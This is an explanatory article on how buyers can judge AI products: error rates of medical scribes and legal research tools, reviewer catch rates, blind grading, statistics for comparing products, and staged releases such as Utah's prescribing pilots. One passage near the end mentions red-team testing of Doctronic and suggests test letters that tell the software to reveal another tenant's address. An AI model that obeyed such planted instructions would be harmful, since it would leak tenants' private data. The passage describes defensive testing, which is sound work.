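Earlier audits of scribes found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, while Fox and colleagues found 23%. Their models often rejected a reported omission if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which accounted for 10 of the 40 rejections the researchers examined. Human reviewers may have looked only in the section where the fact belonged.

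The results are closer when researchers count the same thing. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors rated 356 scribe notes from their own clinic visits and reported an accidental omission in 18% of them. In the three-scribe study, 15.4% of notes had at least one omission. The two studies used different consultations and reviewers, so the similarity could be partly luck.

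Vendors have also published studies of their own products. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all have ties to the vendor, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and in 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. The 31% comes from a single yes-or-no question about hallucinations, so it doesn't confirm the 31.3% from the three-scribe study, a figure that also covers omissions and wrong doses and leaves out anything the models could refute.

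The 20% figure for physicians is valuable because the three-scribe study had no clinician-written notes for comparison. The 11-point gap is better evidence than either figure alone, since the reviewers judged both kinds of note by the same rule. But that rule may have been very broad. Reviewers who found "hallucinations" in a fifth of physicians' notes may have been counting reasonable inferences, or things the doctor saw but did not say aloud.

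According to Fox and colleagues, when another vendor's research group, Vachhani and colleagues (2026), stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as errors, the share of notes flagged for hallucinations fell from 35.2% to 9.1%.

If one vendor reports errors in 5% of notes and another reports 15%, a buyer can't conclude that the first product is better. The comparison is fair only if both vendors used the same or very similar consultations, the same definition of an error and equally strict reviewers. They also have to report the same unit, because errors in 1.5% of sentences can mean errors in a large share of notes. England's NHS requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that the NHS sets no standard for calculating it, so a hospital can meet the requirement with a figure it can't compare with any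 other supplier's.

### Eleven scribes and human note-takers

Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration, led by Ashok Reddy, made a fairer comparison by having 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the same recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes on a 50-point quality scale without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written them (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026).

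The clinicians' notes scored higher on average in all five cases. The gap was largest for a patient with acute back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points and the scribes 20.3. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes did especially badly when there was background noise or the clinician wore a mask, problems that a demonstration in a quiet meeting room would not reveal.

Quality scores can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which two raters scored the same 220 emergency department notes on the original version of this scale. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.07, which is close to no agreement. Averaging many raters' scores helps, and chance disagreement is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 23 points, but five cases are a narrow basis for judging 11 products.

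The clinicians were also not working in a real clinic, where they might have had to write notes between appointments. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient appointments on a similar 40-point scale. The AI notes scored 37.1 and the clinicians' usual notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a comparison of the AI scribe Abridge with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. Note quality was similar for adults, but Abridge's notes were worse for children.

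These results don't necessarily conflict, because a good scribe may write a better note than a tired doctor at the end of a clinic but a worse one than a doctor with nothing else to do. But most buyers can't find out which of the 11 scribes were good. Reddy's team said that contractual limits prevented it from interpreting results for particular vendors. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (2026), an Australian study, also left out the products' names, partly because of "commercial sensitivities".

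### Legal research tools and "hallucination-free" citations

Legal research tools answer questions about the law and cite cases or statutes. Many first search a legal database, then pass the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate the US market, advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". An executive at the other, Thomson Reuters, said the method reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw product "to nearly zero".

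In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions they had publicly registered in advance. The three products they tested hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

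The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis seems to have used "hallucination-free" to mean only that its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation met the vendor's definition, but the answer would have badly misled a lawyer who relied on it.

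The questions were harder than those in a typical day's work because some contained false premises and many concerned areas where the law differs between courts or had recently changed. Critics also objected to the study's first version. That version compared Lexis+ AI with a more limited Thomson Reuters product, and the researchers added the main Westlaw tool in an update, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*. The tests date from 2024, so the figures are no longer a guide to what these products can do.

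In a newer test of a narrower task, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the tools that the two companies sell for surveying the law of all 50 US states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in different states. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw AI 58%. Answering yes to everything would have scored about 50%.

Westlaw AI wrongly reported that a state had the law in question 596 times. Lexis+ AI did so only 97 times, but it found just 29% of the laws that did exist. Laws missing from a Lexis survey are harder to notice than Westlaw's wrong entries, which a lawyer can remove by reading the cited statutes, although that takes time.

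Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key, which US Department of Labor attorneys had spent more than six months compiling. The researchers' own tool, STARA, initially scored 83%. They checked 181 cases in which it had apparently found a law that didn't exist, and in 135 of them the law was real and the attorneys had missed it. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make the same full correction for the commercial products, so the 92% isn't comparable with those products' 64% and 58%. But the correction could not have closed the gap. Even if Lexis+ AI had been right in all 97 of its apparent false findings, its score would have risen only to about 70%.

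How a lawyer uses the product also affects its score. For 24 questions, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50. Half of its answers changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out much of the context they gave the other tools. That may have lowered its score, but its customers face the same limit.

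Smaller vendors did better in a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three legal research products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy on 210 questions. ChatGPT scored 80%, and lawyers working without AI scored 71%. Each AI product's margin of error on a test this size is about five or six points, so the differences in accuracy between them are too small to guide a buyer's choice. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was in citing reliable sources, where they averaged 76% and it scored 70%. The lawyers did better than the AI products in about a third of the question categories, especially those that required close interpretation.

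These tests do not show that the small vendors' products are more accurate than Westlaw or Lexis+ AI, because the questions and scoring rules differed and neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part in the Vals test. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for products like its own. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) also reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. When vendors can withdraw like this, the published scores probably make the market as a whole look better than it is.

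### An advertised error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company after an investigation concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

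Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the settlement was not financial. The settlement therefore doesn't establish how often the product hallucinated.

A buyer could have doubted the claim without an investigation. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. Comparing each summary with the patient's record by hand would take 25,000 hours, even at five minutes each. Software could do it faster, but then the result would depend on how many hallucinations the software missed. A company can also lower its rate by classifying fewer errors as severe.

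The settlement requires Pieces to explain in its marketing what such a figure means and how the company calculated it, according to Mondaq's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG Over Product Safety*. These requirements apply only to Pieces and end after five years. In *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI*, the law firm Kelley Drye suggests that buyers ask other vendors questions based on the settlement's terms.

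### How many errors a reviewer catches

Vendors and officials often reply that errors in drafts matter little because a professional checks every draft. Britain's medical device regulator also relies on this check when it classifies products. Under guidance it published in July 2026, an AI scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device.

Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, describes serious errors that doctors caught in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, including a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it and an instruction to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed. But the doctors filled in error surveys for only 356 of the 7,545 notes they created with the scribe, and nobody knows what they overlooked.

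The most encouraging figure comes from speech-recognition software, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced with this software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may catch fewer of an AI scribe's errors, because an invented examination reads like a real one, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence look wrong.

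Bergman and colleagues (2026), in a study by another scribe vendor that Fox and colleagues cite, report less encouraging results. Using an automated reviewer, they found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians without such help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have been oversensitive. If it was right, the clinicians missed errors in about three quarters of the faulty notes.

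The difference between these two results is large in practice. Suppose a hospital records 10,000 consultations a year and 31% of the drafts contain an error. If reviewers fix almost nine tenths of the faulty drafts, about 380 will enter patients' records uncorrected. If they fix only a quarter, more than 2,300 will.

Doctors' edits provide some further evidence. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewed 248 AI notes and typically added about 50 words to each, which suggests that they noticed some omissions. They deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. If any of the text they left unchanged was invented, it stayed in the record, but the word counts can't be used to measure how often that happened.

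Checking also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, and one who spends much less may be missing errors. Participants in a workshop held by the British regulator warned that clinicians may check less carefully as a product proves more reliable.

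Lawyers' experience suggests that professional responsibility doesn't guarantee careful checking. Afane and colleagues count more than 400 court cases worldwide that involved citations or statutes invented by AI, mostly by consumer chatbots. A lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up, which is much easier than remembering what a patient said an hour ago. The count doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody counts the filings in which lawyers caught the error.

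Hospitals could use a second AI model to check the notes, but such models have the same difficulty with omissions. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues gave AI models pairs of notes and measured how well they distinguished the faulty note from the clean one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered text, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

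*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that clinicians remain responsible for errors in notes they sign, even when AI wrote the draft. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that researchers have seldom compared AI scribes' drafts with the notes clinicians sign. A vendor that relies on human review as a safeguard should be able to say what share of errors its customers' staff catch, and a buyer can ask for that figure along with the product's own error rate.

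## How a buyer without specialists can test on its own cases

Most buyers can't find an independent error count for the product they are considering, and a count from another hospital or law firm may not apply to their own work. They can count errors themselves, because grading a draft letter or a clinical note mostly takes knowledge of the job, which their staff have. But experiments have found that people expect too much of an AI system after seeing a few good answers, and that they change their standards as they grade.

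### What people infer from a few good answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 tasks.

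A person who can solve a hard economics problem can usually do simple sums, but this doesn't hold for language models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household would spend, but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a soccer match, but failed an almost identical question. In both cases, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

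Vafa and colleagues used the survey to predict how well people's expectations would match the real performance of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched best when a user needed only 50% confidence to rely on an answer, but worst when mistakes were so serious that the user needed 99% confidence. Even then, it scored 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly below the best model's 0.392. The ranking is weak evidence about products on sale today because it is a prediction about old models, based on people who had seen a single answer.

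Staff who watch a vendor's demonstration tend to assume that the product can also do similar or easier work. It may fail at that work, so the buyer has to test each kind of task it plans to use the product for.

### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people graded a language model's outputs to help set up automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to work out what those criteria were. The study calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". One person gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

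*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both subject experts and lay users added and refined criteria after reading outputs. They also raised some of their earlier concerns less often, possibly because the outputs had narrowed their attention. It is unclear how much they were learning what mattered and how much they were just reacting to the outputs they had read.

Staff can distort a purchase if they change their grading criteria as they read outputs. If they read product A's outputs first, they may grade product B by a stricter rule, or drop a criterion because A happened not to break it.

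A practice round lets staff fix problems with their grading criteria before the real test. They write the criteria, grade about 20 practice outputs from all the products, and revise the criteria, which then stay unchanged for the real test. *RubricCraft* (2026), which describes a method for improving grading criteria, suggests what to look for. If an output does the job well but fails a criterion, the criterion may be unfair. If two outputs differ in a way that matters and no criterion covers the difference, the list is incomplete. A criterion that every output passes can't help the buyer choose between products, but it may still be worth keeping. For example, even if every product protects other people's personal details in the practice round, the buyer would want to know if one later failed to.

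### Preparing the cases

Suppose a city's housing office is choosing between two products that draft replies to tenants' letters. It can start with 200 recent letters from its own files, replacing the names and addresses. It should draw most at random and pick the rest because they are difficult or rare, such as letters that ask five questions at once, mention a risk of violence or refer to a rule that no longer exists. For each letter, an experienced officer writes down the facts that a correct reply must contain.

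The office should report results for the random and hard letters separately. If a product fails on 4 of 80 random letters and 8 of 20 hard ones, its overall failure rate is 12%, but the best estimate for everyday mail is 5%. Because the product fails on 40% of the hard letters, the office should not use it for mail of that kind.

Before anyone sees an output, the office also writes down what counts as a serious failure, such as a wrong appeal deadline, an invented entitlement or another tenant's personal details. Staff can count clumsy sentences separately. If the office waits until the results are in, people will find it easy to excuse the product they like. The scribe experiment by Fox and colleagues showed that the error count can depend heavily on how failures are defined.

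Staff should run the letters themselves instead of leaving this to the vendors, as Ontario did. They should use the account and settings they would have after buying, and record the date and any version number.

Since outputs vary between runs, the office should run at least some letters several times. A product that makes a serious error on a particular letter in 30% of runs has a 34% chance (0.7³) of making none in three runs. The office needs to decide in advance how to combine the runs. For example, it could count the product as failing on a letter if any run contains a serious error.

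The vendor should not see the letters beforehand, because it could adjust the product to suit them. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may be able to read whatever staff enter, so the letters may no longer be secret after the first run. The office can use 100 letters to choose a product and keep the other 100 for a later check.

### Grading without knowing who wrote what

A colleague who won't be grading puts all the replies into the same format, removes anything that identifies the product and shuffles them. Including the replies that staff originally sent also shows the office how often its own people make serious errors. Two housing officers then grade every reply separately, and a third settles their disagreements.

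Two graders can agree on most replies by chance. If each failed 15% of replies at random, they would agree on about 74.5% of them, because both would pass most replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If these graders agreed on 85% of replies, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.41. A figure that low suggests that the criteria are unclear, and the officers should reword them and grade again.

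Each of the 100 letters has three replies to grade, one from each of the two products and one from the staff. If two graders each spend five minutes on every reply, the grading takes 50 hours in total. That is a lot for a small office, but not for one that will send thousands of these replies.

### Why 12 failures against 20 may not settle the choice

Say product A fails on 12 of the 100 letters and product B on 20, and that both fail on the same eight.

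| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 76 | 12 |
| A fails | 4 | 8 |

Only the 16 letters on which exactly one product failed help show which is better. A failed on four of them, and B failed on the other 12. Both products handled the same 76 letters correctly and failed on the same eight, so those letters don't favor either product.

If the products were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any of those 16 letters. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 12, in either direction, would be about 0.08. This is the p-value of an exact McNemar test, which a buyer can calculate in a spreadsheet with =2\*BINOM.DIST(4,16,0.5,TRUE). If the office had tested each product on a different set of 100 letters, the same totals would have been weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.12 on a standard test.

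By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the test doesn't show that one product is better or that they are equally good. A is still the better choice if everything else is equal. But if B costs half as much, or if one of A's four failures could have led to a tenant losing their home, the office might reasonably prefer B or test further.

The next table shows what the office would find if it tested more letters and the results split in the same proportions. The last column gives the chance of a p-value below 0.05 in a test of that size, if in the long run only A fails on 4% of letters and only B fails on 12%.

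| Letters | Only A fails | Only B fails | p-value | Chance of a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 12 | 0.08 | about 44% |
| 200 | 8 | 24 | 0.007 | about 78% |
| 300 | 12 | 36 | 0.0007 | over 90% |

B makes serious errors on eight more letters in every hundred, but the office would fail to confirm that difference more often than not if it tested only 100 letters. It would usually succeed with 200.

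The office should decide how many letters to test before it starts. If it tests 100, looks at the result, tests another 100 and looks again, the chance of declaring a winner between two equally good products can rise from 5% to about 8%.

### Using a language model as the grader

A buyer with several products and hundreds of cases may want a language model to do the grading. This works best for narrow questions that the model can check against a written answer, such as whether a reply gives the deadline the officer wrote down. Asking the model whether a reply leaves out anything important is riskier, because Fox and colleagues found that models were poor at noticing missing facts.

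Staff have to check the grader's verdicts against their own before relying on it. Suppose they grade 200 replies and fail 20. The grader flags 14 of those 20, and also 9 of the 180 that staff passed. It agrees with staff on 92.5% of the replies, but a grader that passed everything would have agreed on 90%. The buyer learns more by calculating the two error rates separately. The grader misses 30% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good replies.

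The buyer can correct later counts using the grader's catch rate (70%) and the rate at which it wrongly flags good replies (5%). If the grader flags 180 of 1,000 new replies, the true failure rate is probably about (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 20%. The correction is rough because a catch rate of 70% measured on only 20 failures could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

Staff can create more failures to test the grader on. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, uses a model as the grader for 109 criteria. For each criterion, the researchers prepared one spreadsheet that clearly met it and altered a copy so that it clearly didn't. They made sure the grader had to inspect the file to find the fault. They ran the grader three times on each of the 218 examples. After early runs, they adjusted the setup, for instance by changing which parts of the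 files the grader received.

A housing officer could test the grader by planting errors in a good reply, such as changing the deadline or deleting the phone number for legal aid. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so the buyer also needs staff to judge real outputs, including some that nobody used to adjust the grader.

*ValiAssist* (2026) is a tool for checking AI feedback on students' programs. In early research for it, instructors hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they couldn't verify that it would work beyond the example they had seen, so the tool highlights the text that triggered each condition. A buyer can get part of this benefit by having the grader quote the sentence behind each verdict, which staff can then check in a few seconds.

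Staff should check the grader on each product separately. If it misses 10% of product A's failures and 40% of product B's, it will report about 11 failures for A and 12 for B when the true totals are 12 and 20. Staff also need to repeat the check whenever the grader's own model changes.

### Staged release in Utah's prescribing pilot

Even a good result on past files justifies only a limited start. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. Utah has relaxed its licensing rules for the company rather than bought the product, but a buyer could adapt the release plan. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the plan, based on the company's own announcement.

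| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

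The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same basic plan. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a slightly different version, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A severe adverse event sends the product back to full review by physicians. The AI can choose only from approved treatments, and must block or hand over cases such as pregnancy and severe acne. A housing office could copy this approach by having officers approve every draft at first, and again after any serious error.

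A product can still pass or fail by luck. If physicians would agree with it 90% of the time in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. If they would agree exactly 95% of the time, it has a 38% chance of getting fewer than 95. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may also accept a treatment they wouldn't have picked themselves. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the clinicians saw before they decided. A buyer can get a more independent comparison by having staff write down their own decisions on some cases before they see the product's.

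An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions, shows how much the definition of agreement matters. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The figure was 97% if either the first or a second physician agreed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

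The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, not the renewals the first had approved, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% rule before the second review and pass it afterward. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

Utah later tightened the conditions for Doctronic's next stage. Originally the product could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, so a long record with one common type of drug doesn't count as evidence about the others. The housing office could likewise let the software answer repair requests with light checks while officers still approve every letter about evictions.

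Once a product reaches the sampling stage, occasional errors are easy to miss. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with errors that a patient notices.

### Rare harms, security and later changes

If the housing office finds no serious failures in 100 letters, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule. Adding difficult letters can reveal only the dangers that staff think to test for.

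Past files also contain few attempts to abuse the product. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A high agreement rate with physicians would not have revealed these weaknesses, because ordinary patients rarely try to trick the software. Housing staff could write a few test letters that tell the software to disclose another tenant's address, but a skilled attacker might succeed even if those letters fail.

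Later versions need testing too. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns, according to TechTarget, that they may get less scrutiny than the original product. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal and safety plan. Open Contracting Partnership suggests asking how the organization will track versions of its prompts and model settings.

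When a new version arrives, the housing office can rerun the old letters, along with some from its reserve, and compare the two versions as it would two products. If the new version fails on nine letters that the old one handled correctly, and correctly handles three that the old one didn't, the p-value is about 0.15, so the overall decline could be chance. Staff should still read all nine failures, because one wrong eviction deadline may be reason enough to keep the old version.

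## What certificates, registries and outside audits establish

A hospital or council that can't run its own tests may ask the vendor for a certificate instead. Third-party assurance is a check of a product or vendor by an organization other than the seller or buyer. Most certificates a buyer sees cover the vendor's security or management, and few require anyone to measure how often the product is wrong.

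| Document | What it concerns | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether a company's data controls worked over a period of months | An auditor the vendor pays |
| ISO 27001 certificate | How a company manages information security | A certification body the vendor pays |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its work on AI | A certification body the vendor pays |
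| UK registration as a Class I medical device | A low-risk device and its stated purpose | Mainly the manufacturer itself |
| UK certification as a Class IIa or higher device | A riskier device and its stated purpose | An approved outside body |
| New York City bias audit | Whether a hiring tool favors one sex or race | An auditor the employer or vendor pays |

A buyer can't check a vendor's data security by testing its product, so a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate are worth asking for, but neither covers the product's accuracy.

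ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI systems. To certify a company, an assessor checks that it has procedures for tasks such as assessing risks and assigning responsibility, and that it follows them. A company with good procedures is probably more likely to find and fix errors, but the certificate doesn't include an error rate, so the buyer should ask for the test results those procedures produced.

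Medical device certification comes closest to checking performance, since the manufacturer needs evidence for its medical claims. Some certified products are still better than others, as the Sheffield comparison of seven CE-marked lung cancer detectors showed.

A buyer also has to check what a certificate covers. It may apply to the vendor's older software but not the AI product, or to a version the vendor has since replaced.

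### England's registry of AI scribes

The NHS in England has tried to make this paperwork easier for hospitals and family doctors. In January 2026 it published a registry of 19 AI scribe suppliers. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 by October.

The tender notice, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), sets out what a supplier must provide. The supplier must complete the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a standard NHS assessment for digital products, and submit prices, a document on the model's accuracy and bias, and evidence that the product has benefited the NHS. A case study can be enough evidence of benefit. The supplier must also make a demonstration video of up to three minutes for each function, and a company officer must sign a declaration about what the product can do and how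 well it performs.

Procurement staff check that the application is complete, normally within two weeks, and give the supplier feedback on the videos. The process has no common test, so a supplier in England can refilm its own example until the product produces a correct result. Ontario at least gave every vendor the same two recordings.

NHS England acknowledges these limits, telling buyers on the registry page that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds that NHS England does not endorse any supplier on the list and makes only "preliminary completion checks".

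NHS England's announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), gave a different impression. It described tools "being backed by the NHS" that "accurately generate" transcripts and summaries. In support, it cited a study of more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites, in which appointments became 8.2% shorter and clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients. The study assessed only one scribe, so a hospital can't use the result to judge the other suppliers on the list, and the announcement gives no error rate for the scribe that was studied.

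Even the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, has mistakenly called the registry "NHS-approved", and a practice manager could easily do the same.

The registry saves buyers some work, because a hospital can get the documents of 30 suppliers from one place and compare what each has written about accuracy. Under the guidance, each organization should still appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, audit its notes, and confirm that the product works for people with different accents. It should also collect and analyze its own monitoring data separately from the manufacturer's. Organizations also have to define their own measures of accuracy, so two hospitals could hold the same product to different standards.

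Pilots may last no more than four months, and suppliers must meet the same requirements during a pilot as afterwards, so an unchecked product can't become permanent by starting as a pilot. Four months is long enough for a useful trial, since the randomised trial of two scribes by Lukac and colleagues took two months.

A large hospital with a digital team can realistically meet these duties, but a family doctor's practice may have nobody who has ever written a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe to use. The guidance advises organizations without the necessary skills to ask their integrated care board, the regional NHS body, for help.

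### Whether AI scribes are medical devices in England

Sources disagree about this, mainly because the official position changed in July 2026.

Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* summarized the earlier guidance, which treated a scribe as a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. The registry followed that approach. Its tender notice required every supplier to have a Class I registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator. Suppliers also had to show how they watched for safety problems after sale.

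On 29 July the regulator published new guidance, MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), with nine worked examples. The table shows six of them.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
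| Writes the same summary as the first product, but the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders follow-up tests by itself | Yes |

The first and fourth products have the same function and differ only in their advertising. A buyer therefore can't conclude that a registered scribe is more accurate than an unregistered one, because it may be registered only because its manufacturer made bolder claims.

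None of the nine examples settles the status of a scribe that saves its notes without review but does nothing else. This matters to buyers because many of Ontario's approved scribes can add notes to the record automatically.

On the day the guidance came out, NHS England removed device registration from the requirements that suppliers must demonstrate. But it left the old sentence at the top of the same notice, which still says that suppliers "must hold" Class I status. This contradiction probably explains some of the confusion. *Ambient Scribing in the NHS* (2026), an article published the following day by the law firm Bird & Bird, said that suppliers would generally need to register to join the list. A month later, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the regulator had not classified AI scribes as medical devices.

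NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the regulator's chief executive, confirms that products meant only to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products meant to support diagnosis or treatment, or to act automatically, are still devices. Suppliers that joined the registry before the change had to show a Class I registration, but later ones need it only if their product is a device. The registration rule changed about two months after Ontario's auditor published an audit that cited it as an example.

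In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects to the decision, arguing that a scribe does more than record, because it selects the information important enough to include in a summary that a doctor may later rely on to make a diagnosis. The college also worries that individual doctors and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors.

The first point is strong, given how often independent tests have found omissions. But Class I registration would have done little to detect them before sale, because UK rules require certification by an outside body only from Class IIa upward. The bigger loss is probably after sale, because manufacturers of medical devices must by law monitor their products and report serious incidents to the regulator.

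The regulator warns that a supplier can turn a scribe into a medical device by adding a feature. Buyers therefore have to check again after updates. The joint letter asks hospital boards to include these checks in their contracts, along with rights to audit the supplier and manage changes when it updates the AI model.

### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches about mistakes in their records. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts that people sent in.

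In one account, a patient who works in healthcare noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Stanciuc describes other errors. A test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped the first word and the patient was told they had the disease. Another scribe recorded a different drug with a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

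Stories from 44 volunteers can't be used to calculate an error rate, especially since people with a complaint are more likely to write in. One patient reported that a letter was more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. The stories are still useful evidence about the main safeguard, because in several the patient noticed an error that the professional missed.

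Patients can't be relied on to check the scribe's notes. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians may not have used one, but a patient who doesn't know about the scribe has less reason to check the note. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's work.

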